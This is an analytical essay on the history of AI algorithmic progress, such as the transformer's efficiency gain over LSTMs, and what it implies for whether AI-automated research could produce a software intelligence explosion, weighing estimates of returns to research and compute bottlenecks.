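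The disagreement is about the shape of the old method's curve. If LSTMs level off, the compute-equivalent gain becomes undefined, but if they only improve more slowly, it grows and stays finite. Measurements so far suggest slower improvement. The LSTM results of Gundlach and colleagues lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no plateau, although they cover only a narrow range of small models. xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, kept improving up to 7 billion parameters. But it came after years of experience with transformers, so it doesn't show what researchers would have achieved with recurrent networks if the transformer had never appeared. One commenter was sure they would have achieved nothing. Christiano replied that nobody can observe that alternative history, and that LSTMs with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared.

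The two also disagreed about what counts as a single innovation. Christiano described the history of the transformer as something like "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". Yudkowsky didn't consider the transformer a big insight either. His example of a big insight was learning how to train deep networks without the training signal exploding or dying out through the layers. Christiano saw that as an accumulation of small insights, among them residual connections, ReLUs, batch normalization and better initial parameters, most of which came from different places. We can't tell from compute measurements which description is right. Even batch normalization, which saved its inventors a lot of compute, produced no visible jump in the AlexNet series.

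## What the record suggests about a future change of architecture

AI systems may one day do most AI research, and they might find a successor to the transformer. Capability could then jump or continue along the existing trend. Much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems find better training methods, those methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress keeps speeding up without more chips. The past gains matter here because many came while compute was growing, and in such an explosion it would not grow.

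### Progress with compute held constant

James Tillman, writing for Forethought, first gives a reason to expect slower progress. If the future resembles the past, an explosion with fixed compute should start from the 13-month doubling time he estimated for constant compute, not the 7-month one.

Anson Ho applies the same point to the usual model of an explosion in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Its main parameter, r, is the return on research effort. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and there is no explosion. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

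If growth is steady, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, then

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

These are continuous growth rates, so r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain. The table shows r for different choices of yearly gain, with the growth of research effort held constant.

| Yearly gain | Basis | r, compared with the threefold estimate |
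|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | Statistical model of published results | 1 |
| 1.9-fold | Tillman's 13-month doubling | 0.58 |
| 1.57-fold | Recipes and data, small models at fixed compute | 0.41 |
| 1.24-fold | Recipes alone, small models at fixed compute | 0.20 |

Ho points out that existing estimates of r assume threefold progress. He expects his own tenfold figure to raise them several-fold, but by this formula it only doubles them. Dependence on scale would lower r. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), suggests that constant training compute might halve the pace of algorithmic progress and therefore r, which he thinks could well block an explosion. This halving would roughly cancel the doubling from Ho's figure. The last two rows would lower r much further, but they come from small models and leave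 out post-training.

Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he doesn't rule it out. Improving data might not require larger training runs, and he notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. AI researchers might also find methods that help a great deal at existing budgets, or a large number of small improvements. Ho suspects that both would be hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already, but he grants that a data center full of brilliant AI researchers might manage it. He puts the chance of an extreme case, in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in one year, at about 15 percent.

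### How models of an explosion treat scale

When Ho wrote, he knew of no model of an intelligence explosion that explicitly counted larger training runs as a source of software progress. Existing models attributed progress to research effort, either alone or together with the compute used for experiments. In their 2025 study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues also left the effect of scale for future work.

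Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which compute for experiments is the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is compute for experiments, and β and λ are positive. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stops growing, the growth rate falls as A rises, however good the AI researchers are. The model therefore rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, as its creators acknowledge.

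*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the opposite simplification and ignores bottlenecks from compute and data. It uses an estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling of training efficiency, equivalent to a 6.3-fold gain per year. If that rate partly reflects the growing size of training runs, the first doubling would take longer with compute held constant.

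Between these extremes, the result depends on whether more research labor can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that it could, by improving how experiments are designed and selected. If research instead needs labor and compute in fairly fixed proportions, compute limits the number of experiments and the loop stops accelerating.

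*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, considers dependence on scale in an appendix, where capabilities stagnate if training compute stops growing. In the paper's main calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and the figure seems to be rising.

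The paper also gives a reason why architectural progress might be the last to speed up. AI systems probably help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and testing a new architecture takes many. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI research cuts one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and the rapid gains then end unless the other process improves too.

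### Methods that more compute might open up

Tillman's second argument raises expectations. He pictures algorithms in separate pools, each available once training runs are large enough for its methods to work. An explosion at 10³² FLOP might then yield many methods that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. He notes that the human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. He also expects organizing 10,000 people well to bring greater gains than organizing ten well.

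This argument mainly widens the range of possible outcomes. It gives a reason to doubt that future gains will match past ones, but no measurement suggests that the later pools are richer, and they could be poorer.

Readers of *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, split in the same way. One thought the results made a software-only explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another argued that if two changes had produced 91 percent of the progress (the figure in the study's first version), nobody could know what a third would do. In a further reply, a reader granted that the sample was small but said that the other improvements look modest and may already show diminishing returns.

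When a method's gain depends on scale, the size of the jump also depends on when researchers discover the method. A method that improves efficiency 3-fold today might improve it 100-fold if they discover it later, when training runs are larger, so a late discovery would look more sudden. But larger runs also make the method harder to miss. Tillman imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers would still notice it. Very large jumps from overlooked methods should therefore be rare, unless the methods are hard to think of.

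### Finding a method that wins only at scale

A method that is more efficient only at large scale can also be hard to recognize. Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.04, a new one has 0.05, and the two perform equally at 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher who compares them at 10¹⁸ FLOP finds the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute, and will probably drop it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same method would have a 16-fold efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering such methods as well as from using them.

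Small tests can also overstate an innovation's benefit. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Henry Josephson, who co-wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argues in a guest post for Epoch AI that the largest past advances gave little benefit in small models. The transformer doesn't fit this claim well, because its gain over the LSTM was already about 8-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than any later component has shown in comparable tests. Compute-optimal scaling is a better example, because the old and new scaling rules gave nearly the same model at the scale where researchers first tested them.

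Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute discoveries have needed. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. Some examples:

| Innovation | Year of paper | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2016 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
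| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| AdamW optimizer | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some of those nine required many chips. About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. Barnett concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

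The count gives every innovation equal weight, which is a serious limitation if a few of them produced most of the gain. The transformer fits easily under the cap, but the experiments behind compute-optimal scaling exceed it. Their largest fixed compute budget alone, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, is higher than common estimates of GPT-2's training compute. Barnett also notes that his totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed a method at scale. But researchers under a cap could have used their compute more carefully.

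Among innovations whose development used a significant amount of compute, that amount grew 2.53-fold a year. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, so this growth doesn't prove that ideas now need more compute. Barnett projects that the median for these innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, a hundred H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations in a week, 600 times the total for the original transformer paper. A software intelligence explosion that began with today's chips would therefore have far more compute for testing ideas than the transformer's inventors used.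 Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because nobody knows how much compute the next method will need before it outperforms the transformer.

### A new paradigm that matures quickly

Steven Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers who take up a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. A change of paradigm is the exception, because it replaces the method instead of refining it. If he is right, a new paradigm could quickly go from a curiosity to nearly its full strength.

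Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes such a change. He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a learning algorithm similar to the brain's will. His main evidence is that the human cortex already runs such an algorithm, though no one has worked out what it is. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming GPU. He expects that once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and arrive within two years.

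He thinks the modest gains since the transformer support the idea that progress would quickly reach a ceiling, but he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. He also thinks language models improved slowly partly because they need so much data and compute, and that the paradigm he expects would need less.

The image record fits the idea less well, because convolutional networks became 44 times as efficient in the seven years after AlexNet. The NanoGPT speedrun supports both sides. Its 31-fold speedup shows that a design from 2019 could still be improved a great deal, but contestants found the improvements in less than two years once they concentrated on one small model.

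In any case, the premise doesn't settle whether there will be a jump. Christiano holds an even stronger version of it, yet he expects gradual progress. In 2018 he thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come first. He thinks developers would combine it with language models, so its early gains would partly blend into the existing trend. They would also run it on huge clusters before anyone made it efficient. He expects a far larger system to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence.

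Greenblatt also argues that a simple idea can mature slowly. The core of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, but it took years of research to develop. From the record of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, as the earlier trends for notable models imply, that increase would take 1.4 to 2.3 years. Greenblatt acknowledges that it could take much less time if the data centers built for language models were immediately available.

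The record mostly supports Greenblatt, since both the transformer and AlexNet had weaker forerunners. Byrnes accepts that the new paradigm would also have early versions, but he expects them to do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice them until they were almost finished. The past changes don't test that claim, because researchers could measure their early versions against the old methods on the same tasks.

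### Reasoning from four cases

The sample is only four changes. If none of them was a jump of ten years or more, which is uncertain for AlexNet, the true share of such jumps among major changes could still be as high as 53 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the four were a random sample. Only two of the four replaced the basic architecture, and of those, only the transformer has a measured compute-equivalent gain.

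The four are on the list because they succeeded and spread, so they probably overstate what a typical new architecture achieves. The list leaves out any methods that human researchers failed to find. If AI systems are better at finding them, past gains may understate what is left.

People made all four discoveries, and AI systems doing research would have different strengths. Forethought's Davidson expects AI companies to search for many new paradigms in parallel. He also describes a "paradigm tax", meaning that AI systems might be worse at using their own inventions than at using the transformer. They learn current methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, and none would exist for a method that an AI system had just invented. Davidson thinks developers could overcome this, after some delay, by generating examples or by improving how efficiently models learn.

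The most important difference may be that the transformer's gain came over years, as compute grew, while a successor found today could run on existing clusters almost immediately. If the successor's advantage over the transformer grew with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to, going from a test at 10²² FLOP to a full run at 10²⁶ would multiply the gain by about 13. At the past growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, that increase in compute took six and a half years, but a company that already owns the chips could make it in a single training run.

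If the successor also gained 8-fold in its first tests, its total gain would be about 100-fold. That equals four and a half years of progress at 2.83-fold a year, or two years at Ho's tenfold rate. On these assumptions, the change would be more sudden than the transformer's but much smaller than a ten-year jump. With compute held constant, the gain would then stop growing until researchers found another improvement.
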